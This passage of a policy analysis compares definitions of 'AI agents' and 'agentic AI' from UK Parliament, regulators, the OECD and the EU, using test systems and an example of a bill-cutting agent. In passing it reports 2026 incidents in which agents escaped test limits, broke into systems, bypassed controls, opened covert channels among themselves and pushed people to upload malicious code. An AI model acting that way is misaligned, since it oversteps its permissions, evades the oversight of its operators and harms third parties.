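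A definition can also gain authority as other bodies repeat it. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) keeps a glossary of AI terms to accompany its research notes for members of both Houses. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, reproduces some of the entries in a position statement as "UK Parliament definitions". POST does not present them as Parliament's definitions, and it warns at the start of the glossary that definitions "are not universally agreed" and change quickly.

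Philipps, a member of the public, writes in a petition on Parliament's website, *Review & consider the role of agentic AI in Defence, Security & Public Services*, that "AI agents are tools and agentic AI is the system that uses those tools". Hosting the petition does not mean that Parliament accepts this definition.

### What Parliament's researchers define

The Commons Library published its research briefing *AI Safety*, by Elizabeth Rough, on 12 October 2026. It followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, including one in July in which agents broke into a company's systems. In the summary on the Library's website, Rough defines "AI safety" as ways of mitigating the potential risks of AI, and artificial superintelligence as a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. She does not define "AI agents" or "agentic AI", although her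 closing paragraph uses both terms.

Rough's wording still gives some idea of what she means. She refers to agents "from an OpenAI model", which separates the model from the agents and allows one model to run many agents, as the agent loop does. She also distinguishes a system that produces inaccurate outputs from one that acts in unexpected ways. That is close to the difference between a tool and an actor, though in everyday English a chatbot that gives a strange reply has also acted unexpectedly.

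Rough quotes Hansard, the official record of Parliament, to say that the agents took "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". The phrase comes from the minister's September statement, so on this point the Library's impartial briefing repeats the government's account and is not independent confirmation of it.

POST's glossary dates from January 2024, and in June 2026 it still had no entry for "agentic AI" or "AI agent". Its age is the likely reason, since it predates most of the interest in agents. Its list of leading models still includes Google's Bard, a name that Google dropped in February 2024. Agents share features with several of the things that the glossary does define:

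- *Generative AI* produces text, images or other media "in response to user prompts". The examples include chatbots and virtual assistants, so the travel assistant, D, would presumably belong here, even though the seats it holds matter more than the text it writes.
- *Robotics* covers machines "capable of automatically carrying out a series of actions" and moving in the physical world. Without the part about movement, this would describe the coding agent, E, rather well. It would also describe an assembly-line robot that repeats the same weld all day.
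- *Automated decision-making* includes decisions that involve no human judgement and decisions in which software assists a person. It would cover both a program that refuses a benefit claim by itself and a chatbot whose answer an official reads before refusing one, which are respectively an actor and a tool.

MPs also did not clearly distinguish chatbots from agents when they debated AI safety in December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, described a cyber-attack in which Anthropic's Claude had handled 80% to 90% of the intrusion "autonomously", and then people who had developed psychotic symptoms after using chatbots. Claude carried out actions itself, while the chatbots talked to people, but Mohamed presented both as harms from AI and never used the word "agent". Another MP, Sarah Russell, complained that "we do not distinguish very well between what is and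 is not AI". She wanted to separate AI from other technology, but her complaint could also apply to chatbots and agents.

Mohamed's figure also measures autonomy as a share of the work, so an attack can be 80% autonomous. This is a sensible way to describe an operation that people and software carry out together, but it doesn't show whether the software is an agent, because a script could do 90% of a job without choosing anything.

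### From "agentic AI tools" to "the agent alone"

Ministers' language changed a good deal within ten months. In November 2025 an MP asked about new measures to govern "the influence of agentic AI tools". Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, replied in a written answer on 28 November that the government wanted most AI to be regulated "at the point of use – including agentic AI tools" (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He took the phrase "agentic AI tools" from the question.

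"Agentic AI tool" is close to a contradiction if a tool affects the world only when a person uses its output, but the wording means little, since people call nearly all software a tool and Narayan was repeating an MP's words. "Point of use" is more revealing. It normally means that regulators deal with AI in the setting where an organisation uses it, such as a bank or a hospital, instead of regulating the underlying model. This works for a chatbot, because somebody reads the answer and acts on it. With the coding agent, E, the engineer uses it by typing a task, and the damaging action may come six hours later, on a system the engineer was not thinking about.

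Narayan also wrote of "frontier AI, including agentic AI". Frontier AI means the most capable general models of the day. Many of the agents that worry governments run on such models, but agents can also run on less capable ones, and a travel company could build D on a small, cheap model. If a definition made agentic AI a branch of frontier AI, D would count as agentic only while it ran on a frontier model, so its classification could change whenever the company changed supplier.

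The idea of delegation appears in the Lords in February 2026. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, was asked about businesses that deploy "autonomous AI agents". She urged more thought about deployment "the more complex and more sensitive the tasks we delegate to AI" (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). People use a tool but delegate to somebody who will make choices on their behalf, so "delegate" suits E better than "point of use" does.

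Outside Parliament, the Security Minister told a cyber-security conference that the recent leap in frontier models "means agentic AI has arrived" (*Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). This treats agentic AI as a level of ability that the best models had just reached. As a way of arranging software, agentic AI was already three years old, going back to Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. The minister's meaning is reasonable enough, because an agent that cannot finish its tasks is of little concern to a security department. But it would make a poor definition, because nobody could tell whether a mediocre agent counted.

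By September, MPs and ministers were writing about agents as things that act. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September that "several OpenAI agents escaped the test limits" and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She did not explain what an agent was, and a few lines later she asked how developers would stop "AI systems" from bypassing controls, apparently meaning agents.

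Three days later, Narayan (2026), by then Minister for Artificial Intelligence, reported to the House on the summer's incidents in *Artificial intelligence update*. He wrote that in each incident, operators had given an agent a task and left it to work with little further involvement. He added, "How it went about the task was decided by the agent alone." The answer of the previous November contained no equivalent statement.

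The incidents are the obvious reason for the change. The documents' format may also have contributed, since a long statement has much more room to explain how an agent works than a written answer of three short paragraphs.

Narayan's terms vary even within the statement. He says that "frontier AI models" are increasingly able to act autonomously, that "AI agents" caused the incidents, and that the country needs an "agentic AI" incident response capability. When he raises the possibility of stronger protections, he refers to "increasingly autonomous AI systems". A rule for frontier models would apply to the companies that train them, while a rule for agents would also apply to a customer who adds a loop and a set of permissions to a model. Because "increasingly autonomous" describes a direction of change, a regulator would still have to decide how much autonomy brings a system under the rule.

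### What each phrase covers

Narayan's account of the incidents comes closer than any other wording in these documents to describing how an agent works. Reading it phrase by phrase shows what a definition based on it would include.

*A task from its operators* is a starting prompt. Narayan also includes it in his more general description, where he wrote that frontier models can complete long tasks with little or no human intervention "beyond the setting of the task". People who say that agents work "without prompts" leave out that qualification. POST's entry on generative AI may encourage the mistake, because saying that generative AI responds to user prompts could lead readers to conclude that agentic AI doesn't need any. Defining agentic AI that way would include the reminder script, C, and exclude E, which needs a starting prompt.

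In Narayan's phrase "little or no further human involvement or instruction", "instruction" corresponds to follow-up prompts. "Involvement" is broader and must include approvals, and perhaps also a person who watches the log and could step in. Narayan gives no threshold for "little". An agent that stops twice in an afternoon to ask a question has had little human involvement. If its user switches on approval for every command, the same agent may ask for consent two hundred times, though the model still proposes every step.

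The phrase "over hours or days" can only describe the incidents. If it were a requirement, it would exclude almost everything people now call an agent, since Anthropic's study found that turns that long are very rare even for a coding agent.

The phrase "decided by the agent alone" separates C from E, since C's programmer fixed its one action in advance. "Alone" is a little too strong even for E. Operators usually gave the agents rules or details about their environment, according to Narayan's own account, and in one incident hundreds of agents coordinated with one another. The phrase makes most sense if it means that no person chose the steps.

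These phrases do not quite separate agentic AI from an ordinary chatbot, which can satisfy nearly all of them. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay on the Corn Laws. The student sets the task, gives no further instruction while the chatbot is writing, and leaves every decision about structure and wording to the model. The chatbot is still a tool, because nothing happens outside the conversation until the student does something with the essay. Another part of Narayan's statement excludes it, where he writes that models can "act autonomously" and "use digital tools", meaning software tools. A definition based on his statement would need to say both that the system chooses its own steps and that those steps have effects beyond the text it shows its user.

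Narayan's examples of "consequential actions" are mostly straightforward. Agents got round technical controls, entered systems they were not supposed to reach and set up channels to communicate with one another. But the list also includes attempts "to get real humans to take action in the real world", for instance by uploading malicious code. In those cases, as with a chatbot, a person stood between the agent's output and the final effect. But the agent had itself decided to contact somebody who had not asked it anything, and could send the message without its operator's approval. Contacting the person was already an action, even though it was still up to that person whether the code went online.

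### "Autonomous" in the glossary and the Lords briefing

POST and the House of Lords Library explain in similar terms what makes AI autonomous. POST, drawing on a 2023 government policy paper, refers to systems that can make decisions "without the intent or ongoing control of a human". The Lords Library refers to systems that can do so "without ongoing human guidance". Neither was defining agentic AI, but the Lords Library seems to treat autonomous and agentic AI as closely related. It cites the government's *AI Insights* guidance on agentic AI in a footnote to its paragraph on autonomous systems, and describes a study entitled "Agentic misalignment" as being about "autonomous AI models".

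The glossary does not make clear what human "intent" has to cover. An engineer who asks E to speed up a database intends the database to run faster but has no intention about the fortieth command. If intending the task is enough, E does not meet the definition, and neither does any other system with a starting prompt. If the intention has to cover each decision, even A meets the definition, since nobody intended its choice of adjectives. Narayan's statement treats actions beyond what operators intended as a sign that something has gone wrong, whereas POST's entry makes a lack of human intent part of what autonomy means.

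The Lords Library avoids this problem by leaving out intent. The word "ongoing" also allows for a starting prompt, because an instruction at the beginning is not ongoing guidance. The briefing adds that such systems can automate tasks that need "flexible and adaptive problem solving", which makes it hard to include C. This is clearly the better of the two explanations to use for agents.

The House of Commons Library's definition has two weaknesses as a way to distinguish a tool from an actor. First, because it uses the word "can", a coding agent that asks for consent to every command would still count as autonomous, since it is able to work without guidance. That would suit a regulator worried about what a product might do after a customer changes a setting, but it does not describe how the product behaves on a given day. Second, the definition refers to decisions, not actions. A bank's program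 may decide without guidance that an applicant is a poor risk. The program is a tool if a loan officer reads the score and makes the final choice, and an actor if the refusal goes out automatically, but "make decisions" describes it equally well in both cases.

Philipps's petition goes further than either explanation by describing agentic AI as acting "independent of human oversight". Oversight can mean watching and stepping in when necessary, which is how experienced users of coding agents tend to work. Under Philipps's wording, E would stop being agentic as soon as an engineer checked its log. The Lords Library's account is preferable because it doesn't exclude supervised agents. It describes autonomous systems as working without ongoing guidance, and separately reports that some experts fear future ones could also evade oversight.

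### The five test systems

The wordings differ most on the simple cases among the five test systems. They all count E as agentic, if "intent" in the glossary refers to single steps.

| Wording | A: chatbot | B: chatbot that searches | C: reminder script | D: travel assistant | E: coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POST: decisions "without the intent or ongoing control of a human" | Only if choosing words is a decision | Yes, if choosing pages is a decision | Only if choosing words is a decision | Yes, until payment | Yes |
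| House of Lords Library: decisions "without ongoing human guidance" | Only within one reply | Only within one reply | Hardly: nothing to solve | Yes | Yes |
| Reuters: "make decisions and take autonomous action" | No action | Barely: it only searches | Acts, but decides only the wording | Yes, until payment | Yes |
| Narayan, September 2026: uses digital tools and decides how to do the task | No digital tools | Barely: a few searches | No: the programmer decided | Yes, if approval counts as "little" involvement | Yes |

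Reuters' clause works fairly well here because it requires both a decision and an action. That excludes C, which acts but decides only its wording, and A, which decides what to write but doesn't act. The phrase "unlike generative AI" is a problem, though, because the model inside E is generative AI. In the same article, Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, is concerned about increasingly sophisticated forms of generative AI that influence financial decisions. A bank could use that phrase to argue that its agent is exempt from a rule on agentic AI because it runs on a generative model.

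Whether D counts as autonomous depends on whether the definition refers to guidance or control. A person who clicks "yes" to a payment has given no guidance about how to plan the trip, so D is autonomous throughout under the Lords Library's wording. But the click is plainly a form of control, so under POST's wording D stops being autonomous at the payment page.

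## How the UK's digital service and regulators define it

Officials who build government services and regulators who oversee companies define agentic AI more carefully than ministers and MPs do, because they have to tell people which systems their advice covers. Between December 2025 and October 2026, four UK bodies published or updated five accounts of agentic AI. None of these is law, and the law firm Slaughter and May noted after one of them appeared that agentic AI has no legal definition. The accounts differ mainly because each body uses the term for a different purpose.

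### Advice for engineers

The Government Digital Service, which helps departments design and run online services, wrote *AI Insights* for the people who do that work. *AI Insights* describes AI agents as "small, specialised pieces of software" that make decisions and work alone or together towards a system's objectives. It defines agentic AI as systems "composed of agents that can behave and interact autonomously" to achieve their objectives.

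On its own, this definition would cover a lot of older software. For example, a program that reorders stock when a shelf runs low is small and specialised, and it makes decisions. The Service distinguishes agentic AI, in which a language model helps to plan the steps, from "legacy agents", which follow fixed steps in response to events and are often used to simulate large populations. This distinction is more useful than the definition, which doesn't mention language models.

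The Service does not require the model to plan everything. In what it calls orchestration, a central controller keeps the stages in order. For example, an online shop always checks the customer's account before it looks up prices, and the model only selects the function to use at each stage. In choreography, parts of the system react to events. An out-of-stock item triggers a back-order, and its later arrival triggers an email to the customer. Most agentic systems combine the two. Engineers have good reason to fix the order of steps when they already know it, as with payment before delivery. But the guidance sets no minimum for how much the model must decide, so a shop with ten fixed stages and one choice left to the model is hard to classify.

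The Service includes autonomy in its definition, but it also warns that complete autonomy may remove human oversight. These positions are compatible if autonomy comes in degrees, and most of the later definitions explicitly state that it does.

### The ICO's first definition

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. On 8 January 2026 it published a report on agentic AI in its Tech Futures series, which looks at how new technologies may develop. The ICO says the report is neither guidance nor a statement of what it formally expects from companies.

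The ICO begins with the parts of a system. A developer takes a language model, or another large general-purpose model, and connects it to databases, memory, operating systems and "ways of interacting with the world". The ICO calls this "scaffolding" the model, and the result is "what industry is calling agentic AI". Such systems are "likely to display, to some extent", four capabilities:

- *Perception*: working with many kinds of input, including material that nobody wrote for a machine to read.
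- *Planning*: dividing a task into smaller ones and checking for errors.
- *Action*: using software tools, running code, and dealing with people or other agents.
- *Learning and memory*: adjusting to feedback and remembering what a user prefers.

The words "likely" and "to some extent" mean that a system could lack any one of these and still qualify. The ICO narrows the subject to systems that pursue goals autonomously, adapt to new situations and show some ability to reason. It leaves out agents that do one limited task and cannot learn new approaches. It also leaves out chatbots with no external software tools, though it has seen people call these "AI agents".

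The ICO had a practical reason to define agentic AI by its parts. One of its main findings was that a system's design, including which data and software tools it can reach, affects how data protection law applies to it. For example, a model that can open a patient's records poses a much greater risk to privacy than the same model when it can open only a restaurant's booking page.

### From using tools to delegating

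The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law. Its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (9 March 2026) states that agents "sense (perceive their environment), decide and act". A thermostat arguably does all three, but the CMA excludes traditional automation because it follows predefined rules, and today's chatbots because they mainly generate responses. To call a system agentic, the CMA looks for a combination of some freedom from continuous supervision, pursuit of a goal, reasoning over several steps and, potentially, action across different services, rather than any single technical feature.

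For consumers, the CMA describes the change as one "from using tools to delegating outcomes", which is close to the difference between a tool and an actor. A person using a price comparison site chooses from a list, but a person who delegates the job to an agent may see only the new contract. The CMA worries that the agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that earn others more money. A comparison site can do this too, but its users can look further down the list.

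On the same day, the CMA published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which uses "agent" more loosely. One of its examples is a service that asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The customer still has to act on the recommendation, so by the research paper's standard the service is closer to a chatbot. The looser usage is probably an advantage here. A business can break consumer law by misleading a customer, whoever completes the purchase, and companies could use a strict definition to argue that their misleading chatbot was not an agent.

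The CMA and the ICO also belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The DRCF's foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (31 March 2026) describes "a shift from AI as a tool, to AI as an agent" that acts for its users. The four regulators wrote it to encourage debate and say that it does not indicate policy.

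The DRCF takes its definition of agentic AI from the Government Digital Service, but defines agents separately as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". It then divides an agentic system into three layers. In the travel assistant, D, they would be:

| Layer | What it contains | In the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Technical system | The agents and their means of communication | The model, its memory and the code that runs the agent loop |
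| External environment | Other software, people and physical objects, where actions take effect | The airline's booking system |
| Human interface, where there is one | The means of setting goals and supervising | The app, with its button to approve payment |

The third layer is optional, so a system can be agentic even if nobody supervises it. People can also supervise an agent indirectly by checking what it has done, as when they notice a strange charge on a bank statement.

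The DRCF is the only one of the four bodies to say directly that searching for information does not make a system an agent. Many chatbots can look things up, but an agent uses what it finds in an "autonomous plan–act loop" to complete a task with several steps. This test is clear, but the DRCF also offers a broader one, which is whether the technology lets a service "take in data, make decisions, and carry out actions". It applies this test to algorithms with or without a language model. A bank's program that blocks suspicious card payments passes it, though the program plans nothing and each decision takes one step.

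The paper also describes five levels of autonomy. A "tool" only responds to requests and takes no outside action. An "assistant" plans a few steps and leaves the user to carry them out. An "operator" completes a limited job, such as an expense claim, once somebody has authorised it. A "collaborator" can start and coordinate work but needs approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" manages resources and improves itself with little help. In March, the DRCF thought the top two levels were still largely theoretical, but incidents the following summer suggest they were closer than it thought.

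The scale does not fit well with the paper's opening claim that agentic AI is a shift away from tools, because the DRCF also refers to banks using "Agentic AI systems at the tool, assistant and operator levels". The five levels are therefore better understood as a scale for AI services in general, with agents beginning somewhere around "operator".

The March paper improves on the DRCF's earlier wording. When the DRCF invited views in October 2025, it described agentic AI as "initiating actions without direct human prompts". That description fits the reminder script, C, better than it fits most agents, which start from a prompt. The March paper refers instead to "limited supervision".

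### The ICO's second definition

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on how data protection law applies to agents. It defined agentic AI as a computer system made up of one or more agents. According to the National Law Review (2026), the ICO defines an agent as a system built on a large language model that can draw on software tools, a memory and an environment, and that has "some level of autonomy" in how it uses them to carry out a task. The agent's goals may come from the user or the person the information is about, or they may be "intermediate, self-defined objectives intended to achieve an overarching goal".

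The call had 45 questions and closed on 20 November. The ICO will use the answers in guidance due in spring 2027, according to a blog post by one of its executive directors, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). The answers will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The October text therefore has more practical weight than the January report. It also sets out what the ICO currently expects from companies on six subjects, which The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises.

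The new definition is narrower than January's in that it requires a language model and no longer mentions other general-purpose models. It is otherwise broader, because the ICO has dropped learning and reasoning from the definition, along with the exclusion of agents that do one limited task. An agent that only processes refunds might have fallen outside the January definition, but it now qualifies if it has some freedom in how it uses its software tools.

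The National Law Review advises companies deciding whether to respond that they need not worry much about whether their systems match the definition exactly. This is sensible because data protection law applies to personal data whatever kind of software handles it. If a company persuaded the ICO that its product was not an agent, some guidance about agents would no longer apply, but the company would still have the same legal duties.

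### Verdicts on the five test systems

| System | *AI Insights* | ICO, January | CMA research paper | DRCF | ICO, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Chatbot, training alone | No | No: no software tools | No: it only responds | No | No: no software tools |
| (B) Chatbot that searches | Barely: it has one capability to use | Unclear: it has a software tool but adapts little | No: it only responds | No: searching is not enough | Probably: it has some freedom over its searches |
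| (C) Reminder script | No: fixed steps | No: too limited | No: predefined rules | No: it plans nothing | No: the model controls no software tool |
| (D) Travel assistant | Yes, if one agent is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an agent | Yes |
| (E) Coding agent | Yes, if one agent is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an agent | Yes |

The definitions agree on A and C. The reminder script was hard to classify under definitions based on the absence of a person, but these five definitions all include some test of whether the software chooses what to do.

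The definitions differ most on the searching chatbot, B. The CMA and the DRCF leave it out because a person still has to act on the answer. It probably counts under the ICO's October wording, because it has a language model, a software tool, the conversation as its memory and the web as its environment, and it decides what to search for. The ICO has good reason to include it. If somebody asks B about a colleague's illness and it puts the colleague's name into a search engine, it has disclosed personal data without buying or changing anything.

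D and E raise a smaller problem. If agentic AI must be a system "composed of agents", a coding agent working alone may not count as agentic AI. The Government Digital Service almost certainly did not mean to exclude it, since it says that agents can work independently. But the DRCF copied the plural and describes agentic AI as what results when several agents interact. The ICO avoids this ambiguity with the phrase "one or more".

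### An agent told to cut the bills

The ICO's wording about goals matters more to its work than which systems count as agentic. In January it listed dividing a task into sub-tasks as something agents can do. In October it called these sub-tasks objectives and recognised that the system may set them itself.

The DRCF imagines a user who tells an agent to "sort my bills". Suppose a company offers such a service through an app, and a customer asks it to cut her household bills. She connects her bank account. The agent might then work as follows:

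| Step | Objective | Who set it | What happens to personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut the household bills | The customer | She gives the app access to her account |
| 2 | Find regular payments | The agent | It opens a year of bank statements |
| 3 | Decide which payments she could cancel | The agent | It sees monthly payments for glucose sensors and infers that she has diabetes, so it keeps them |
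| 4 | Find cheaper travel insurance | The agent | It enters "diabetes" on an insurer's quotation form |

Every step the agent takes is meant to help, and it would be a worse agent if it cancelled the sensors. But by step 4 an insurer has received information about the customer's health that she never gave to anyone.

Under the data protection principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must specify why it is using personal data and keep any later use compatible with that purpose. When the agent's own objectives count as goals, the company has to consider each use separately. If only the customer's goal counted, the company could say that all four steps served the purpose of cutting her bills. Looking for regular payments clearly fits that purpose. Inferring an illness to decide whether a payment is optional fits less well, since the agent could have asked, "Do you still need this subscription?"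 Giving the inference to an insurer is a new use. The ICO's position, as The Legal 500 reports it, is that a new use does not become compatible with the original purpose just because an agent has found it.

The company could try to avoid the problem by describing its purpose as "managing your finances", which might cover anything. In January, the ICO listed overly broad purposes among the new risks of agentic AI. According to The Legal 500, the ICO also says that neither a customer's instruction nor a contract gives a lawful basis for everything an agent goes on to do, and that different stages may need different bases.

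A company cannot assess each of an agent's objectives beforehand, because the agent sets its own objectives as it works, perhaps several in a minute. The company can restrict the kinds of action the agent may take, or make it stop and ask before it uses information for something new. The ICO accepts that extra notices and approvals may add "friction" for users. The October definition identifies this difficulty, but the ICO has yet to explain how a company should check purposes that did not exist when the task began.

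*Data minimisation* means using only the personal data that a purpose requires. In January the ICO wrote, as quoted by the compliance company NAVEX, that organisations need a "justifiable reason" for an agent to access information. *The autonomous governance frontier* (2026), a commentary on the January report by the law firm Freeths, gives the example of an AI travel agent that should see a budget figure but not the user's full transaction history. The bills company could likewise use an ordinary program to pick out payments to energy, phone, broadband and insurance companies, and show the agent only those, leaving out any payment for the sensors.

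It would also miss a forgotten gym membership, so the company has a commercial reason to ask for everything. Such a broad purpose makes this easier to defend, because almost any transaction might reveal a saving, and so almost any data can look necessary.

The filter has to run before the model reads the statements. In an agent loop, each result stays in the text the model works from, so the payments for sensors are still there when the model reaches the insurance form. The company could instruct the model to ignore health information, but that is weaker protection than never supplying it.

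Health information is "special category data", which organisations may use only if they meet stricter conditions, such as having the person's explicit consent. Someone who agrees to share a bank statement has not agreed to have a health profile built from it. In January the ICO listed the unintended inference of special category data as a risk. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports that in October the ICO raised the possibility of an agent disclosing such data to an unauthorised third party.

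The inference may also be false. Some people without diabetes wear glucose sensors to monitor their diet, and the customer may be buying them for her husband. If he is the one with diabetes, the agent has given the insurer false information about her based on his condition, even though he never used the app. The law firm blog Inside Privacy notes the ICO's concern that agents can produce new personal information at scale and so make accuracy problems worse.

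### Who answers for the agent

In the ICO's view, the bills company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to look for an illness. In the ICO's announcement of the October call, Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The January report had already said that organisations remain responsible for the agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate".

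The other regulators also hold organisations responsible for their AI agents. The DRCF writes that a degree of autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to obey the law. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

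Comparing an agent to an employee helps establish who must answer for a mistake, but is less useful for working out how to prevent one. A clerk who sees a customer's medical payments usually knows not to mention them to an insurer, and may lose the job for doing so. An agent has no job to lose, so the company has to rely more on limiting what the agent can see and do. The ICO expects the level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" choice, The Legal 500 reports, and suggests that companies register each agent to a named owner with a set purpose and permissions.

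When several companies are involved, it can be harder to tell which is responsible. Data protection law places most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The ICO has found that some AI developers call themselves controllers only for building, maintaining and securing their systems, and treat everything afterwards as someone else's responsibility. It wants organisations to "interpret the concept of a controller broadly", and says that setting an agent's permissions and access controls may be enough to make a company a controller. The bills company is very likely a controller because it chose to request whole bank statements. The firm that supplied the model might also be one if it decided what the agent could reach. The customer probably isn't, because the law exempts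 people who handle data for purely personal or household reasons.

The customer's approval would do little to change this. If the app asks her to confirm the new insurance policy and she clicks "yes", she has agreed to a price but may not know that the form mentions diabetes. The ICO similarly tells organisations to look at the whole workflow when automated decisions significantly affect people, such as a refusal of cover, because a person's involvement at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. A reviewer should understand the system and have the authority to change the outcome.

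If the customer complains, the company will need to find out what happened. The ICO recommends logs for this, and *AI Insights* says that an audit log of an agent's function calls should be standard practice. But a log detailed enough to explain the insurance form would probably also contain the inferred diagnosis. The company would then have to protect the log as health data and decide how long it could justify keeping it.

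The ICO and the CMA also advise consumers on how to protect themselves. Their joint recommendations, which Malcolm passed on in November, include starting an agent in its most limited mode, checking whether a permission is for one task or ongoing, and not connecting every account the service suggests. The bills customer could have uploaded four bills and kept her bank account private. But she would have had to guess that a request about bills could lead to a disclosure about her health, which the company was much better placed to foresee.

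## Definitions from the OECD, the EU and other governments

The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published on 13 February 2026, surveys how academic and technical sources define AI agents and agentic AI. The paper is not binding on governments, but lawmakers do borrow the OECD's definitions. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as an OECD recommendation.

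### What the OECD found

The OECD's researchers broke its definition of an AI system into elements such as objectives, outputs and autonomy, then checked which of these appeared in each definition of an agent. They reviewed 18 sources, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, and the outputs were typically actions. Most also mentioned autonomy. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness came up often, but only four mentioned the data a system takes in. Because authors often copy one another's definitions, these counts show how people use the terms but not which features matter most.

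The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", though people often use the terms interchangeably. It describes AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use software tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt to changing circumstances. Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents", which divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision.

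The coding agent, E, fits nearly all of the second description. It breaks a large task into smaller ones and works for hours with almost no supervision. But if E is a single agent, it is not agentic AI in the OECD's sense. Two cautious agents that sort a mailbox together would come closer to the definition in that respect, though they could do far less damage.

The number of agents also depends on how a programmer arranges the code. Suppose E's developer splits E into a planner, which lists the steps, and an executor, which carries them out. Both can run on the same model with different instructions and keep E's permissions. E now counts as several co-ordinated agents, although it cannot do anything new.

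The term "multi-agent system" already describes groups of agents. Having a name for them is useful because one agent can pass a mistake on to another, and if different companies run the agents, it may be hard to establish who caused the harm. The OECD's two definitions work well enough if rule-makers write "AI agent" when they mean to include E, because a rule on "agentic AI" that used the OECD's wording would not cover E.

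The paper also separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, which even a thermostat has. Agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting a strategy. By that standard E has only limited agency, because an engineer sets its main goal and it chooses only the smaller ones.

Different definitions also affect statistics on agent use. The paper cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which about half of respondents used AI agents or planned to. According to PPC Land, the survey defined agents as autonomous software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention" using AI techniques. That would arguably include the reminder script, C, so the survey may have counted a good deal of simple automation.

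### One agent or several

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also reserves "agentic AI" for groups of agents. It describes AI agents as "single systems that can autonomously perform certain tasks", whereas agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents" (quoted in Darous). France's national computer science institute, Inria (2026), found such co-ordination in all the definitions it reviewed.

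Other official bodies require only one agent. Spain's data protection authority describes an agentic system as "one or more agents", as the ICO did in October. New Zealand's business ministry defines agentic AI as a system or program that performs tasks for a user "by designing its workflow and using available tools", which describes E well. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, uses one definition for both terms, covering any program that can make decisions or carry out actions using AI models. C would qualify because it sends a message that a model wrote.

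The Australian Government's addendum on agents for its public bodies separates the terms differently, calling an AI agent a "component" and agentic AI a "system pattern". The component takes in information, keeps track of its situation and uses software tools to pursue a goal. The pattern adds an orchestration layer, software that co-ordinates the work, controls access to tools and brings in a person when necessary. The addendum first describes agentic AI as a class of co-ordinated agents or AI systems, but later says that the orchestration layer may co-ordinate "one or more agents", so E alone can qualify as agentic AI if it has such a layer.

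This approach usefully draws attention to the software around the model. But the addendum also says that many AI agents stop at predictions or recommendations, which conflicts with its definition of an agent as something that executes actions. The definition also includes good behaviour, since an agent acts "within assigned permissions and constraints". Under a literal reading, a coding agent that exceeded its permissions would stop being an agent just when the rules for agents mattered most. Limits on what an agent may do are better written as duties for the organisation that runs it.

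### How the EU AI Act covers agents

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has no separate category for agents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may also adapt after deployment, but does not have to.

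The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, treat a system as autonomous enough even if it waits for somebody to type something, as long as no person controls or specifies its exact output. Even A, the chatbot without software tools, meets this test. C as a whole probably counts as an AI system too, because the Act excludes only software that just follows rules written by people, and a language model writes C's message.

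The Commission comes closest to distinguishing tools from actors when it discusses outputs. A recruitment program that suggests a candidate for a manager to consider produces a recommendation. "If these recommendations are automatically applied, they become decisions," the Commission writes. The program can make the same calculation with or without a manager present. Article 3(1) lists both recommendations and decisions, so this difference does not affect whether the program is an AI system.

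In November 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The list of outputs does not mention actions, but the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive. An agent's action also begins as text that the surrounding program carries out, and text that a program applies automatically is a decision under the Commission's reasoning about recruitment.

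The Commission has since given its own answer on its help desk for the Act. The law firm ECIJA reported the update in May in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. It considers the Act's existing definitions of systems and models "sufficient to cover AI agents", but calls its views "only preliminary at this stage".

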